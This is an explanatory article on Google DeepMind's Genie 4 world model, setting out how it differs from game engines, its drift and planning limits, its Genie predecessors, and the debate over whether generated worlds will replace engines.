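# Genie 4 and AI-generated worlds in video game development

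## How games are built and what a world model does instead

Genie 4 is an AI model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. It generates a place as video with sound, frame by frame, while a user walks around in it and changes it by typing. Google announced the model on 27 October 2026 and opened it to developers on 19 November, with sessions limited to two minutes. Researchers call this kind of software a world model because it predicts how an environment will look, and in some cases sound, after each user action.

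Most video games instead use a game engine, software such as Unity or Unreal that runs a game's rules, physics, graphics and sound from code and stored files. A game built on an engine and a world generated by Genie 4 can look much alike on screen. In both, a player presses a key and a character walks through a forest. But the two turn the key press into a picture in different ways, and most of the disagreement about what Genie 4 is good for stems from that difference.

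### From concept to release

A commercial game often takes years to make, and the most expensive ones cost more than $200 million and involve hundreds of people. Unity's *The games production cycle* notes that there is no agreed list of stages. Still, the order is roughly the same everywhere. A team settles on a concept, builds prototypes and writes a design document. Production comes next and is long and costly. Programmers write the code, while artists and sound designers make the final 2D images, 3D models, audio and lighting listed in Unity's *A game development process*.

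Developers call each of these stored pieces an asset. Anyone on the team can open an asset, change it and use it again, so an artist who repaints a door once changes every copy of it in the game. Testing runs alongside production and becomes the main work towards the end. After release, the team patches the game, adds new content and supports customers. Unity says this stage is often no less demanding than the original development for a game that runs as a continuing service.

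A prototype is a rough playable version of a game that a team makes to test an idea before full production. Teams do this because nobody can tell from a description whether a game will be fun. Unity's *Why Prototype?* says this is true even of professionals with years of experience. Lecturers at Technische Universität München describe a prototype as something fast and cheap that answers one specific question about the game. They say it should not grow into the finished product or use the same technology. Harvey Mudd College's *Game Prototyping* recommends ignoring quality, not getting attached to the prototype, and considering making it out of paper.

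Prototypes can also test things other than fun. *What's the point of prototyping?*, from the design newsletter GMTK, describes how the makers of *Thronefall* built some prototypes purely to compare art styles and camera angles. Other prototypes test whether something is technically possible, such as checking for collisions among 20 moving images at 30 frames per second. An ugly prototype has done its job if it leads a team to drop a dull idea in an afternoon. This low standard favours generated worlds, because a team doesn't need editable assets or tidy code from a prototype it plans to throw away.

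### The loop inside a game engine

A running game repeats the same cycle many times a second. The *Game Loop* chapter of the programming textbook Game Programming Patterns breaks this cycle into three steps: read the player's input, update the game, and draw the picture. The engine also plays any sounds the update triggers. The loop doesn't wait for input, so a monster keeps attacking even when the player does nothing. At 60 frames per second, each cycle has to finish in about 16 milliseconds. Game engines provide this loop and call the developer's own code from inside it.

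The middle step works on the game state, which is the stored facts of the game at a given moment, such as positions, health, inventory and which doors are open. The engine draws each picture from the state and then discards the picture, which the next turn of the loop doesn't need.

Suppose a player comes to a locked door with a key. The engine has stored the door's position, a value that marks it as locked, and a list of what the player is carrying. The player presses the "use" button, the input step registers the press, and the update step runs a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. In simplified form the rule might be:

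```
if use_pressed and player_near(door) and door.locked:
    if "brass key" in inventory:
        door.locked = false
        start(opening_animation, creak)
    else:
        start(rattle)
```

The engine then draws the door a little further open in each frame. The player can walk away for three hours, save the game, switch off the machine and come back a week later, and the door will still be unlocked because the save file records it as unlocked. A player without the key cannot open the door, however many times they press the button.

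At a large studio, even a door takes many people to make. *The Door Problem*, by the game designer Liz England, uses doors to explain what each of them does. An environment artist turns a painting of a door into an object, and an animator makes it swing. A sound designer creates its sound, and an audio engineer varies that sound with the player's position. Someone puts a red light over the door for locked and a green one for open. A gameplay programmer makes the door lockable by script, and a level designer picks the event that unlocks it. A tester then checks the door by running at it, standing in the doorway until it closes, dying and reloading, and throwing grenades at it.

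Many of England's questions are about rules and can't be answered with a picture of a door. For example, how does a player tell a door that will open later from one that never will? If the door locks behind one player, what happens to a second player who is still outside?

Testers also rely on engines being deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same outputs. Game Programming Patterns points out that once a tester finds the inputs that caused a bug, the same inputs will cause it again. A game can lose this property if each computer advances it by however much time has passed since the last frame. Rounding errors then build up differently on fast and slow machines, so in a game between two players, the same bullet can end up in a different place on each player's machine. The book recommends updating the game state in fixed time steps and letting only the drawing speed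 vary.

### The same door in a world model

A world model also takes in a button press and puts out a picture, but it does so without rules written by a programmer or a list of stored facts. It predicts the next frame from the frames it has recently generated and the player's latest input. That frame joins the recent ones, and the cycle repeats. The limited stretch of recent output that the model uses is called its rolling window.

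In the world model's version of the scene, the player again stands in front of the door with the brass key visible in one hand. The model is trained on a vast amount of video, in which people who walk up to a door holding a key mostly open it, so the next frames will probably show the door opening. To the player this looks like the engine's version, but no value has changed from locked to unlocked, because no such value exists unless the designers add one.

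The difference appears when the recent frames no longer show something the game depends on. If the player pocketed the key some minutes ago and those frames have left the rolling window, nothing in the model's input distinguishes a player who has the key from one who doesn't, and the door may open for either. Once the player walks away and the door leaves the window too, the model has to make it up again when the player returns, and a door that was open may now be shut or a different color.

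In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the basic contrast as one between engines, which maintain explicit state, and learned world models, which have to reconstruct it from the frames they generate. They link this difference to drift, the gradual, unintended change of objects and details during a session. An early example was Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft* that the companies Decart and Etched put online in late 2024. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Genie 2* that a player who looked straight up at the sky or straight down at the ground came back to a new world. A frame that shows only blue sky gives the model very little information for rebuilding the landscape.

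World models can still pick up behaviour that looks like rules. *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024) presents GameNGen, an image generator that its developers adapted to imitate the shooter *DOOM*. It ran in real time on a single AI chip, opened doors, and kept a tally of health and ammunition, though it did not copy the game exactly. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, emphasizes that the model learned all this from gameplay video, without anyone giving it a rule about ammunition.

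That is correct, but the model depended on a finished game. Its roughly 900 hours of training video came from automated play of *DOOM* itself, and another survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), points out that *DOOM* supplied the rules and states in that data. Programmers had written those rules in the 1990s, and the model learned their visible effects. *DOOM* is also a convenient subject because a bar at the bottom of the screen shows health, ammunition and key cards, so a good part of the game state is visible in every frame. A designer who has just invented a rule has no such recordings to train a model on.

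Google DeepMind has filmed something close to the door example. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) generated a forest scene with two cabins, one with a red door and one with a blue door. They then told SIMA, an AI agent that plays games from written instructions, to open each door. SIMA sent keyboard and mouse inputs, and Genie 2 generated the resulting video. This is decent evidence that the model had learned what opening a door looks like. However, the prompt for the scene mentioned no lock or key, so the demonstration didn't test whether the model could keep a locked door shut.

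Chance can also affect what a world model generates. The first Genie model chose each frame by random sampling, so the same button press in front of the same door could give different results on different tries. Outtakes from Genie 2 include a garden where a ghost appears while the player is pressing nothing. In a game built with an engine, a programmer would treat the ghost as a bug and look for the line of code that put it there, but a world model has no such line.

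Developers can combine the two methods. In a design with code-driven state, ordinary game code holds the rules and facts, and a neural network only draws the picture, so the door's locked value would exist as it does in an engine. Wu and colleagues consider it an open question whether the field will settle on single models that learn everything or on systems that combine a learned generator with explicit physics engines and planners.

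### From Genie 1 to Project Genie

Learned world models are older than Genie. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small model of an environment and let an AI agent practise inside the model's predictions. Such models usually needed recordings that paired each frame with the action that led to it, but video on the internet almost never comes with a record of which buttons the player pressed.

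*Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model that learned without a record of players' button presses. The team trained it on 30,000 hours of footage from 2D platform games, in which a character runs and jumps from ledge to ledge. During training, one network received a run of frames and the frame that followed, and summarized the change with one of eight codes. A second network had to rebuild the later frame from the earlier frames and that code. With only eight codes available, the first network had to use them for the changes that mattered most. After training, the team discarded both networks but kept the codes, which a player could choose from instead of pressing buttons. The main model then predicted the next frame from the past frames and the chosen code. New players had to learn what each code did by trying it, but its meaning stayed consistent across worlds,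 so Bruce and colleagues compare the process to getting used to an unfamiliar controller.

The resulting model could turn a photograph or a childlike sketch into something playable. It had about 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), but its training clips ran at 10 frames per second and measured only 160 by 90 pixels, which is tiny by later standards. It worked on sequences of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds, so a key that had left the screen two seconds earlier was no longer in its input.

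Genie 2, which Google DeepMind announced on 4 December 2024, moved to 3D. It generated a world from a single image and responded to keyboard and mouse input. Worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, though most of the published examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Those examples came from the full version of the model, while a slimmed-down version ran in real time with lower picture quality. Parker-Holder and colleagues wanted the model mainly to generate environments for training AI agents, but they also suggested that artists and designers could prototype faster by turning concept art into explorable environments.

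Real-time play at a reasonable quality arrived with Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. It generated worlds from a text prompt at 720p and 24 frames per second, and kept them largely consistent for a few minutes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain that this was hard because the model has to take account of a growing history of frames several times a second, while small errors accumulate. They put its visual memory at about one minute. The model still stored no 3D scene. Users could now make a text edit, a typed instruction that changes the world while it is running, for example to start rain or add a character.

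Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledged that characters could directly perform only a narrow range of actions, that putting several independent characters in one world was still a research problem, and that sessions lasted minutes when a game might need hours. Google gave access only to a small group of academics and creators.

Google released Project Genie, a consumer app for creating and exploring worlds with the Genie models, on 29 January 2026. Shares in several game companies fell just afterwards. The app was open at first to adults in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026). A user described a world and a character in text or images, adjusted a preview picture, chose a first-person or third-person view, and entered the world. Users could also rework existing worlds by building on the prompts behind them.

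Sessions stopped after 60 seconds. Text edits, which were part of the Genie 3 demonstration in August, were missing at launch, and Rivas and colleagues warned that characters could be slow to respond or hard to control. Users could download a video of their session at the end, but it contained no assets, such as a door, that a developer could put in a game.

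## How Genie 4 generates and edits a world

Genie 4 adds sound and brings text edits to Project Genie. In *Genie 4*, the post that announced the model, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) also promise more advanced physics, more natural human movement, and steering by Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models.

Genie 4 generates everything the user sees and hears, with help from two Gemini models. Gemini Omni, which Google also offers as a video generator, helps the scene look and behave like the real world. Gemini 3.8 Flash follows the scene as it unfolds and plans what should happen next. In a conventional game, artists and physics code determine how the scene looks and behaves, and designers write scripts for what happens next.

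### Specification and release

Like Genie 3, Genie 4 generates 720p video at 24 frames per second, and it adds stereo sound. It therefore has to finish a frame about every 42 milliseconds, and a full two-minute session has 2,880 frames. Each frame has 64 times as many pixels as one from the first Genie.

凤凰网科技's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report on the developer release, lists some restrictions. Developers can't change the frame rate, and the picture is always 16:9 widescreen, so a team planning a phone game that players hold upright can't see it in the right shape. The model can't take live audio or video as input or search the web. All its output carries SynthID, an imperceptible watermark that helps identify the video and sound as AI-generated.

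Google released Genie 4 in stages. On 27 October 2026, only trusted testers could use it, including people in games, film, journalism, education and engineering. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access through Project Genie for eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November. *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (Google, 2026) announced access for developers on 19 November. The Gemini API lets other companies' software use Google's models. Google also added Genie 4 and some starter apps to AI Studio, its website for trying out models.

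The day after the announcement, Google's own page offered AI Ultra subscribers only a waitlist. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, likewise reported that only the testers had access and that subscribers would have to wait some weeks. A Chinese article published that day, 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), instead reported that Google was already sending the model to subscribers in batches.

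Genie 3 stayed in the app when Genie 4 arrived. Google extended Genie 3 sessions to three minutes at the same time, so they now last longer than Genie 4 sessions.

### One session step by step

Google DeepMind's web page for Genie 4 includes the prompts for many of its demonstrations. In one, a middle-aged man in a loose brown suit plays the saxophone on a concrete platform in a misty lake. The user starts with both a picture and text, moves around the scene, and then changes it.

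The picture supplies the platform, the man, a small twisted tree and a glowing amber sphere. The text adds the look of grainy 16mm film under an overcast sky, a camera that can glide over the water independently of the man, and the sounds of wind, water and the saxophone, with no background music. The prompt isn't entirely consistent, because it specifies the picture as the exact first frame and later specifies a slightly closer view. A game engine would need a single camera position, but Genie 4 can produce a view from the loose description.

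Once the first frames are on screen, the user takes control with a keyboard and mouse. If the user turns the camera left, the platform moves towards the right edge of the frame, and a stretch of lake comes into view that was not in the original picture. Genie 4 has to generate that stretch as it appears, with the same light and film grain. In a game engine, an artist would have modelled the far shore in advance.

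The user can then type an edit. 智东西's *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the launch, describes two edits to this scene, one that adds a whale to the lake and one that turns the weather to snow. Besides adding snow, the model has to match the light to the new weather and keep the man and his suit the same. The man should also keep playing his saxophone, as the opening prompt asks.

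Other prompts on Google's page have two fields, one for the environment and one for the character. The character can be an object, such as an empty rowboat among water lilies or a watermelon on a stone plinth. Prompts vary widely in length. One describes little more than the Royal Opera House after a show and a member of the audience. The prompt for a dragon race states in several ways that the rider's body must never appear. The prompt for an underwater scene specifies exactly two axolotls, repeats the number, and ends with an instruction not to add legs.

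Those instructions seem to reflect earlier attempts that went wrong. In a game engine, a programmer who wants two axolotls creates two, and the number stays at two until some code changes it. With Genie 4, the user can only request two and has to watch the screen to see whether the model has produced them.

One prompt describes something close to an actual game, a first-person ski run with digital arrows, route markers and coin-like targets ahead of the skier. Genie 4 can generate all of these as part of the picture. But the prompt doesn't include a score, and a coin disappearing as the skier passes through it would not by itself mean that the coin had been counted.

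Google DeepMind states that all the published recordings come from real-time sessions with these controls and that it shortened them. The recordings are good evidence of what the model can produce and how it responds to a user, but weaker evidence of how often a session goes well or what the removed footage looked like.

### Picture and sound from one model

According to 凤凰网科技, Genie 4 still works over a rolling window and does not build a lasting 3D world behind the picture. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) compares the same method in Genie 3 to how a language model chooses each new word from the text so far.

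雷峰网's *拉爆游戏引擎？*, a technical analysis from a Chinese technology site, describes the prediction as depending on three things: what has appeared so far, what the user is doing with the controls, and what text currently applies. With sound included, a simplified version looks like this:

```
P(next frame, next sound | recent output, controls, current text)
```

The expression is the probability of each possible continuation, given the three inputs to the right of the bar. In the saxophone scene, the recent output shows the man and the lake, the controls move the camera left, and the text is a request for snow. Genie 4 generates a continuation that fits all three.

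Picture and sound are together on the left of the bar because a single model predicts them jointly, according to an interview reported by 虎嗅网 with Hang Qi, a Google DeepMind research engineer who co-wrote the launch post. A simpler design would use one system to generate a silent picture and a second to add sound. But the second system would have very little time to work out from the finished picture what had just happened.

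In one demonstration of joint prediction, a young deer wades through a river in a landscape of stained glass, and Genie 4 generates the sound of splashing along with the image. In a game engine, a programmer would link a stored splash to the moment when a hoof touches the water. Genie 4 has no stored splash or programmed link and relies instead on having learned which kinds of sounds and images go together. Gangwar notes that the model also adds background noise to suit the place, such as wind or waves, without the user having to ask.

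Characters can also talk to the user and to each other, and what they say changes with events in the scene. Qi said the Gemini models help somewhat when a sound depends on understanding the situation. For a designer, this is quick but hard to control. A character can react to something nobody planned, such as the arrival of a whale, without a writer or a voice actor. But if a puzzle depends on a guard saying one exact sentence, the designer has no recording of it to play.

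Google says that Gemini Omni anchors the simulation in real-world appearance and behaviour, and the demonstrations include spinning maple seeds, rippling silk and a crowded railway platform. Google hasn't published the network's structure, so outsiders can't tell how the anchoring works. Genie 4 might be a further-trained version of Omni, or it might have learned from Omni in some other way.

The demonstrations also don't measure how accurate the physics is. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Google's launch examples come with no reproducible benchmark that compares the model's predictions with measured motion. A watermelon that bursts convincingly in one clip may burst differently, or not at all, under slightly different conditions. Such inconsistency hardly matters in a scene meant to show a mood, but it matters a good deal in a platform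 game, where players need every jump to go the same distance.

Running all this live also caused some loss of quality. Qi said the team had to keep adjusting the model and its components to balance picture quality, speed and computing power.

### Changing a scene by typing

Google called text edits in Genie 3 "promptable world events". *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk, presents them as a way to ask "what if" questions about a running world. In Genie 4, a user can type instructions to change the weather, move the camera, or add people and objects. Gemini interprets each instruction using what is already on screen, so that the change fits.

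In a user's test described by 虎嗅网, the scene is a Victorian tea table with cakes, hot coffee and a mouse in a suit. The user types that a porcupine walks past, then that the mouse grows wings, and then that it flies. The mouse takes off and lands on a coffee cup. The user can also steer the mouse with the keyboard and switch between first-person and third-person views, and the scene stays coherent throughout.

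In the third instruction, "it" could refer to either the porcupine or the mouse, and the system chose the mouse, which had wings. It also filled in details the user hadn't typed, such as where the mouse should land. But according to 虎嗅网, the user asked for one porcupine and a row of them walked past behind the cup. Extra animals may help a designer who is looking for ideas, but extra characters would invalidate a test of whether a single enemy can sneak past a guard.

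An edit takes effect from the next frame. 雷峰网 explains that the model can't regenerate everything it has already shown for each new instruction, because that would take far too long in a live session. It has to continue from the existing frames, even if they contradict the new text. For example, if a user asks for snow, it has to start falling on a lake that was clear a moment before.

Genie 4 also has to make the requested change without altering anything else, which is difficult because it generates the whole picture again for every frame. If a game engine adds wings to a mouse, a coffee cup in the same scene stays as it was because no code has changed it, whereas Genie 4 has to generate the cup again along with the wings.

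### How the planner works

A model that continues a scene from its recent frames won't necessarily carry a sequence of events through to its end. 虎嗅网 gives the example of a fire on a kitchen stove, which should produce smoke, then set off the sprinklers and make the people in the kitchen react. Without some kind of plan, the model may keep generating video in which the events no longer make sense.

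Gemini 3.8 Flash plans how to carry out the user's requests. In one demonstration, the user asks for meteors in the sky and for a crane to walk to a piano standing in the snow. According to 智东西, Gemini first splits such a goal into smaller steps. While Genie 4 generates the scene, Gemini analyses the incoming frames, tracks the task's progress, and checks whether each step is complete. Gemini also keeps guiding the scene when the user types nothing.

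Suppose the plan for the crane has three steps: turn towards the piano, cross the snow, and stop beside the keys. When the crane is halfway across, the user types that the piano slides down a hill, so the second step now leads to the wrong place. Gemini has to detect the change in the new frames and replace the rest of the plan, perhaps by sending the crane down the slope. A designer scripting this in a game engine would have to anticipate the slide, or the crane would walk to where the piano had been.

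The loop depends on how well Gemini can judge from the picture what has happened. 雷峰网 illustrates the problem with another Google demonstration, in which a robot arm uses a pipette to put liquid into a laboratory plate. The picture shows the arm come down, pause over the plate and rise, but it may not show whether the liquid went into the right well. If Gemini treats the end of the movement as the end of the task, it will mark a failed step as complete.

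There is also a risk of circular confirmation, which seems to me the more serious of the two problems.

雷峰网 describes a possible error in which the plan given to Genie 4 says that the arm succeeds, Genie 4 generates a picture of success because the text describes one, and Gemini treats the picture as proof. Google's prompt for the pipette scene states that the arm dispenses the liquid, so a video of it doing so is weak evidence that the arm was in the right position. A physics engine avoids this problem because it calculates the result from positions and forces, regardless of what the designer hoped for.

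Timing makes the loop harder still, because Genie 4 can't pause the world while Gemini analyses it. If an analysis took one second, Genie 4 would generate 24 more frames in the meantime. 雷峰网 gives the example of a motorcycle approaching a red light. By the time Gemini's instruction to slow down arrives, the motorcycle may already be in the junction. Engineers could attach a time to each instruction and discard those that arrive too late, but Google hasn't published how it coordinates the two models.

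### A robot that plays draughts

Google calls the pairing of Gemini and Genie a hybrid world model. Gemini works out the structure of the world and the order of events, and Genie generates what the user sees and hears from moment to moment. The research team describes the pairing as a language model working with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a picture.

The clearest example is a simulation of Apollo, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, playing draughts (checkers). The planner in this experiment is Gemini 4 Argon instead of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Argon turns the user's request into a detailed plan and passes the steps to Genie 4 as text captions while the simulation runs. Genie 4 then generates video of the robot carrying them out.

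Argon can decide on the robot's move, but Genie 4 has to turn the captions into continuous movement. One caption might tell the robot to pick up a piece, and the next to put it on a particular square. The robot has to keep hold of the piece between the two captions. 雷峰网 notes that the second caption should change the path of the arm and the piece in its hand without disturbing the other pieces.

Draughts is a demanding choice because its rules are exact. Each piece is on exactly one square, and a captured piece leaves the board for good. A conventional draughts program stores the position of every piece and rejects illegal moves. Argon can plan a legal move, but Genie 4 generates the board as a picture, so Argon has to detect from the video if a piece changes colour or slips onto the next square. 雷峰网 suggests adding a separate program to check positions, legal moves and the winner. That program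 would need reliable information about the board, however, and could repeat Argon's mistakes if it relied on the same faulty picture.

Google DeepMind presents the game as an early robotics experiment and gives no figures for how many moves were legal. The demonstration shows that one model can direct another through a series of connected actions while the video runs. A game designer could use the same setup for a short quest, with Gemini tracking what the player should do next. Google expects future hybrid models to also use the logic of code, which would bring them closer to a design in which code controls state.

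### Known weaknesses and missing details

Google acknowledges that objects and visual details in Genie 4's worlds drift, and that the drift gets worse with longer sessions, more user movement, and more complex edits. These are also the things a game designer is most likely to do with a generated world. A test with little camera movement and no typed prompts would avoid most of the drift, but it would be a poor test of how well Genie 4 works for games.

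Drift appears even in the footage Google chose to publish. Popular AI collected observations from viewers on the discussion site Hacker News, who noticed a second castle appearing during the dragon race and a tower changing from square to round within about 11 seconds, well within the two-minute limit. In a motorcycle scene, a rider who starts without a helmet later has one, although the prompt specifies that the driver wears none. These observations don't show how common such errors are, but anyone can check them against the video.

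Complex interactions are another weak point. Google DeepMind says accurately modelling users, several independent characters and a shared environment is an unsolved research problem. 智东西 also says complex physical interactions and spatial accuracy still need work. Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, so a studio that wants a faithful copy of a particular street would still have to build it.

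Text inside the scene is also unreliable. It is often clear only when the user includes the words in the opening description, so a shop sign planned in advance can be readable, but a letter the player finds later may not be. Two of Google's prompts, for the stained-glass landscape and for an illustrated city, forbid text. Sound has similar problems, and Diego Rivas of Google DeepMind admitted in the interview reported by 虎嗅网 that the team hasn't fully worked out how to make audio or text accurate.

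Much of the design is undisclosed. Google DeepMind's page doesn't give a parameter count or describe the training data, both of which Bruce and colleagues published for the first Genie. 雷峰网 adds that Google hasn't explained how text captions enter the network, how long an instruction stays in force, or how Gemini confirms that a step is complete.

The largest gap concerns what information Genie 4 stores internally. 雷峰网 suggests that information about objects may exist only implicitly, in the patterns the network carries over from recent frames, or that the system may also keep a structured record of objects, their positions and the results of events, and use it to guide the picture. The second design would be closer to the game state in an engine, though engineers would have to keep the record and the picture consistent. Popular AI cautions that visible drift doesn't prove that Genie 4 lacks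 an internal representation of space, because a model could have one and still use it unreliably.

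## The view that generated worlds will replace game engines

Some people expect models like Genie 4 to replace game engines entirely. They see drift and the two-minute limit as early defects that a few more generations of the technology will fix.

Supporters of this view start from the fact that a neural network can learn how a game behaves from recordings of people playing it. Generated worlds have also become much sharper and longer-lasting since early 2024, and supporters see no reason for the improvement to stop. They argue that if a model can generate the world as the player walks through it, studios will no longer need most of their 3D modelling, level building and engine code, or the software they use for that work. Much of a game's budget pays for this work. Kachwala (2026), in *Videogame stocks slide on Google’s AI model*, reports that some premium games take five to seven years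 to develop and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Who expects replacement, and who expects a new medium

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, the 2024 paper about imitating *DOOM*, contains the clearest statement of the replacement view. It presents its model as a step towards games that consist of a neural network's weights instead of lines of code. Shlomi Fruchter, one of its four authors, later co-wrote Google's announcement of Genie 3.

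Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2024 that games in which AI generates every pixel during play could be largely a reality within five to ten years. His prediction covers only the images, so a game that kept its rules in ordinary code could still fulfil it.

Elon Musk said in October 2025 that the game studio of his AI company, xAI, would release an AI-generated game before the end of 2026. But even a game released on time might provide little evidence about world models, because AI can also write the code and make the assets for a game that runs on a conventional engine.

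After Project Genie opened in January 2026, enthusiasts on social media suggested that later versions could reduce the need for game developers. Video Games Chronicle's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped* notes that the enthusiasts left out the tool's considerable limitations.

Others predict a new kind of entertainment alongside games. Joost van Dreunen, who teaches the business of games at New York University, told Kachwala that the real change will come when AI-based design creates experiences unique to it, instead of speeding up existing work. 虎嗅网 describes a possible open world that exists for a single player, whose every choice sets off the next turn of the plot. It also quotes a user on X who called the prospect "spiritual opium" on an epic scale.

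The two predictions need different evidence. To replace engines, generated worlds have to do what engines do, such as keeping a locked door locked, but to become a new medium they only need an audience. People might enjoy exploring a strange place that changes behind them and still buy conventional games. The rest of the argument for replacement therefore depends on how much of an engine's work world models can take over.

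### Three games learned from recordings

The best support for the idea that a network can learn a game comes from three systems, each of which imitated one existing title.

GameNGen, the *DOOM* model from 2024, ran at 20 frames per second on a single TPU, Google's own type of AI chip. Its developers showed people pairs of very short clips, one from the real game and one from the model, and asked which was real. With clips of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds, people chose correctly only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is impressive as a test of the images but much weaker as a test of the game, because clips that short give viewers almost no chance to notice when something from earlier play has been lost. The model could use only about three seconds of past play. The player's ammunition count remained available because it was always on screen, but a monster left behind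 in another room was not.

A few months later, Decart and Etched released Oasis, an imitation of *Minecraft* that anyone could try online. Players could break and place blocks, and the model generated the result. It had no lasting map, so a house could vanish once it was out of view, which is a serious problem in a game that is largely about building things and returning to them.

Microsoft announced its model, Muse, in February 2025. The company trained it on recordings of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a multiplayer combat game by the Microsoft-owned studio Ninja Theory, and presented it mainly as a way for designers to explore ideas. In April 2025, Microsoft released a playable online demo that used a faster version of the model to imitate the 1997 shooter *Quake II*.

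The *Quake II* demonstration used only the last 0.9 seconds of play, so, as Microsoft acknowledged, a player could get rid of an enemy by looking at the floor for a second, or move to another part of the map by looking at the sky. The health figures were also unreliable. The training recordings covered one part of one level, and the picture froze when a player reached the end of that part.

A longer memory would not remove the limit shown by the frozen picture. All three systems had to learn from a finished game, so a studio that wanted such a model of its own new game would have to build the game first.

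Genie avoids this problem by learning from a broad range of video instead of from one title, so it can generate places that nobody has built. But a model trained on *Quake II* has examples of what the game's weapons do, while Genie 4 can only give a newly invented weapon an effect that looks plausible or one that the user describes in text. The case for replacement requires a single model that can both generate new places and reproduce a game's specific rules, and so far the evidence for each ability comes from different systems.

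### How quickly the worlds have improved

The Genie models improved quickly, at least up to the summer of 2025. The first, from early 2024, generated tiny images at about one frame per second. About eighteen months later, Genie 3 generated roughly 1,500 times as many pixels per second and kept a world largely consistent for a few minutes. The first model's blurred platform games were a poor guide to what the technology could do within two years.

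A more recent example comes from heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, which includes an interview the Genie researcher Jack Parker-Holder gave at Google's developer conference in May 2026. The article lists moving people, background sound and 4K resolution as things the model could not yet produce, and Parker-Holder said the team had good ideas for the next few steps. By the end of October, Genie 4 had sound and more natural human movement.

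Resolution and frame rate, however, have not changed since August 2025, and the figures for duration are less encouraging than they look. 虎嗅网, citing The Verge, reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as the trial version of Genie 3. But one minute was the limit Google set in its consumer app in January, and Google had already described Genie 3 as consistent for a few minutes the previous August. Subscribers can now use Genie 3 for three minutes at a time. Session limits depend on what Google is willing to spend and show as well as on what the model can do, so they are a poor measure of progress.

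Parker-Holder also said in the interview that world models are where large language models were in 2021. He was partly describing the market. Many companies are building very different things under the name "world model", which makes them hard to compare, and he expects a few large ones to dominate in the coming years. A supporter could still take his remark to mean that the breakthrough is about a year away, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

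A game that takes 40 hours to finish lasts 1,200 times as long as a Genie 4 session, a gap of a little more than ten doublings. Many measures of computing have doubled ten times, so the gap alone doesn't rule out replacement. But a longer session also requires the model to retain more information. A generated forest could look excellent for all 40 hours even if, within the first ten minutes, the model had lost track of which inhabitants the player had killed.

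In a related criticism, Wu and colleagues argue that the usual evaluations of image and video generation overestimate progress because they reward how good a picture looks and give too little weight to whether its structure, timing and causes make sense. Most of the visible improvement from Genie 1 to Genie 4 is of the kind these evaluations reward, so it is stronger evidence that generated worlds will look better than that they will be able to run a game.

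### From a generated scene to a game

Supporters have good reason to say that a generated world saves production work. 虎嗅网 lists the usual steps as art design, 3D modelling, a physics engine and programming, and expects world models to let developers create explorable scenes from ordinary language. In the saxophone scene on the lake, nobody had to model the far shore or record the water.

The argument is weakest where it moves from generating a scene to generating a whole game. In Liz England's example of the door, Genie 4 can do a version of the work of the environment artist, animator and sound designer. It can't replace the programmer who makes the door lockable or the level designer who decides what unlocks it, because their work consists of rules. The tester might even have more work, since the door may behave differently on each attempt.

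Several financial analysts disputed this view in early 2026. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google’s Project Genie isn’t an industry killer* (2026) quotes Piotr Poniatowski of mBank, who called Project Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator". Its users couldn't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot. Andrew Marok of the investment bank Raymond James wrote that investors had concluded that engines are obsolete from the claim that world models can generate environments. He argued that this skips the hard part, because finished games structurally rely on deterministic behaviour.

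Marok also distinguished creating a game from delivering it to a huge audience, with multiplayer modes and years of updates. Van Dreunen likewise told Sherwood News that lasting value in games comes from things that take years to mature, such as player communities and the teams that run a game after release. A world model produces neither, but that is less of an obstacle to replacing game engines than the missing rules. A company with a generated game worth playing could presumably build a community around it, as companies have done with other games.

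Supporters have a better reply on rules, because Google expects its future hybrid world models to use the logic of code as well as Gemini's planning. If Gemini wrote and ran the rules for a new game and sent Genie instructions for drawing it, a studio might not need to buy an engine from Unity or Epic Games, the maker of Unreal. In that sense, the generated world would have replaced the engine.

But the system would still store whether the door was locked and apply a rule when the player pressed "use", so it would contain the part of an engine that Genie 4 lacks. Some of the disagreement about replacement is therefore about what counts as an engine. The companies that sell today's engines could lose their business to such a system, but that would not show that prediction from video can replace stored facts and rules. Unity's chief executive expects world models to supply his engine with material.

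### The share price falls of January 2026

The replacement view reached a much wider public through the stock market. Google opened Project Genie on 29 January 2026. The next day Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, closed down 7.93%. Roblox, a platform on which users make and play games, closed down 13.17%, and Unity about 24%. Unity had fallen as low as $27.80 during the day from the previous close of $38.40, a drop of about 28%, although Video Games Chronicle gives it as 35%. Nintendo and the Polish studio CD Projekt also fell.

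The falls in share prices are weak evidence that generated worlds will replace game engines, though many people read them that way. One reason is that Take-Two fell as well as Unity. Unity sells an engine, so it would suffer directly if studios stopped needing engines. Take-Two sells finished games and would save a great deal of money if worlds became cheap to make. Its shares fell anyway, so investors were probably worried about something besides engines. Sherwood News suggests they feared a sharp increase in the supply of games, some of them copying well-known characters. That could hurt publishers even if all the new games ran on Unity.

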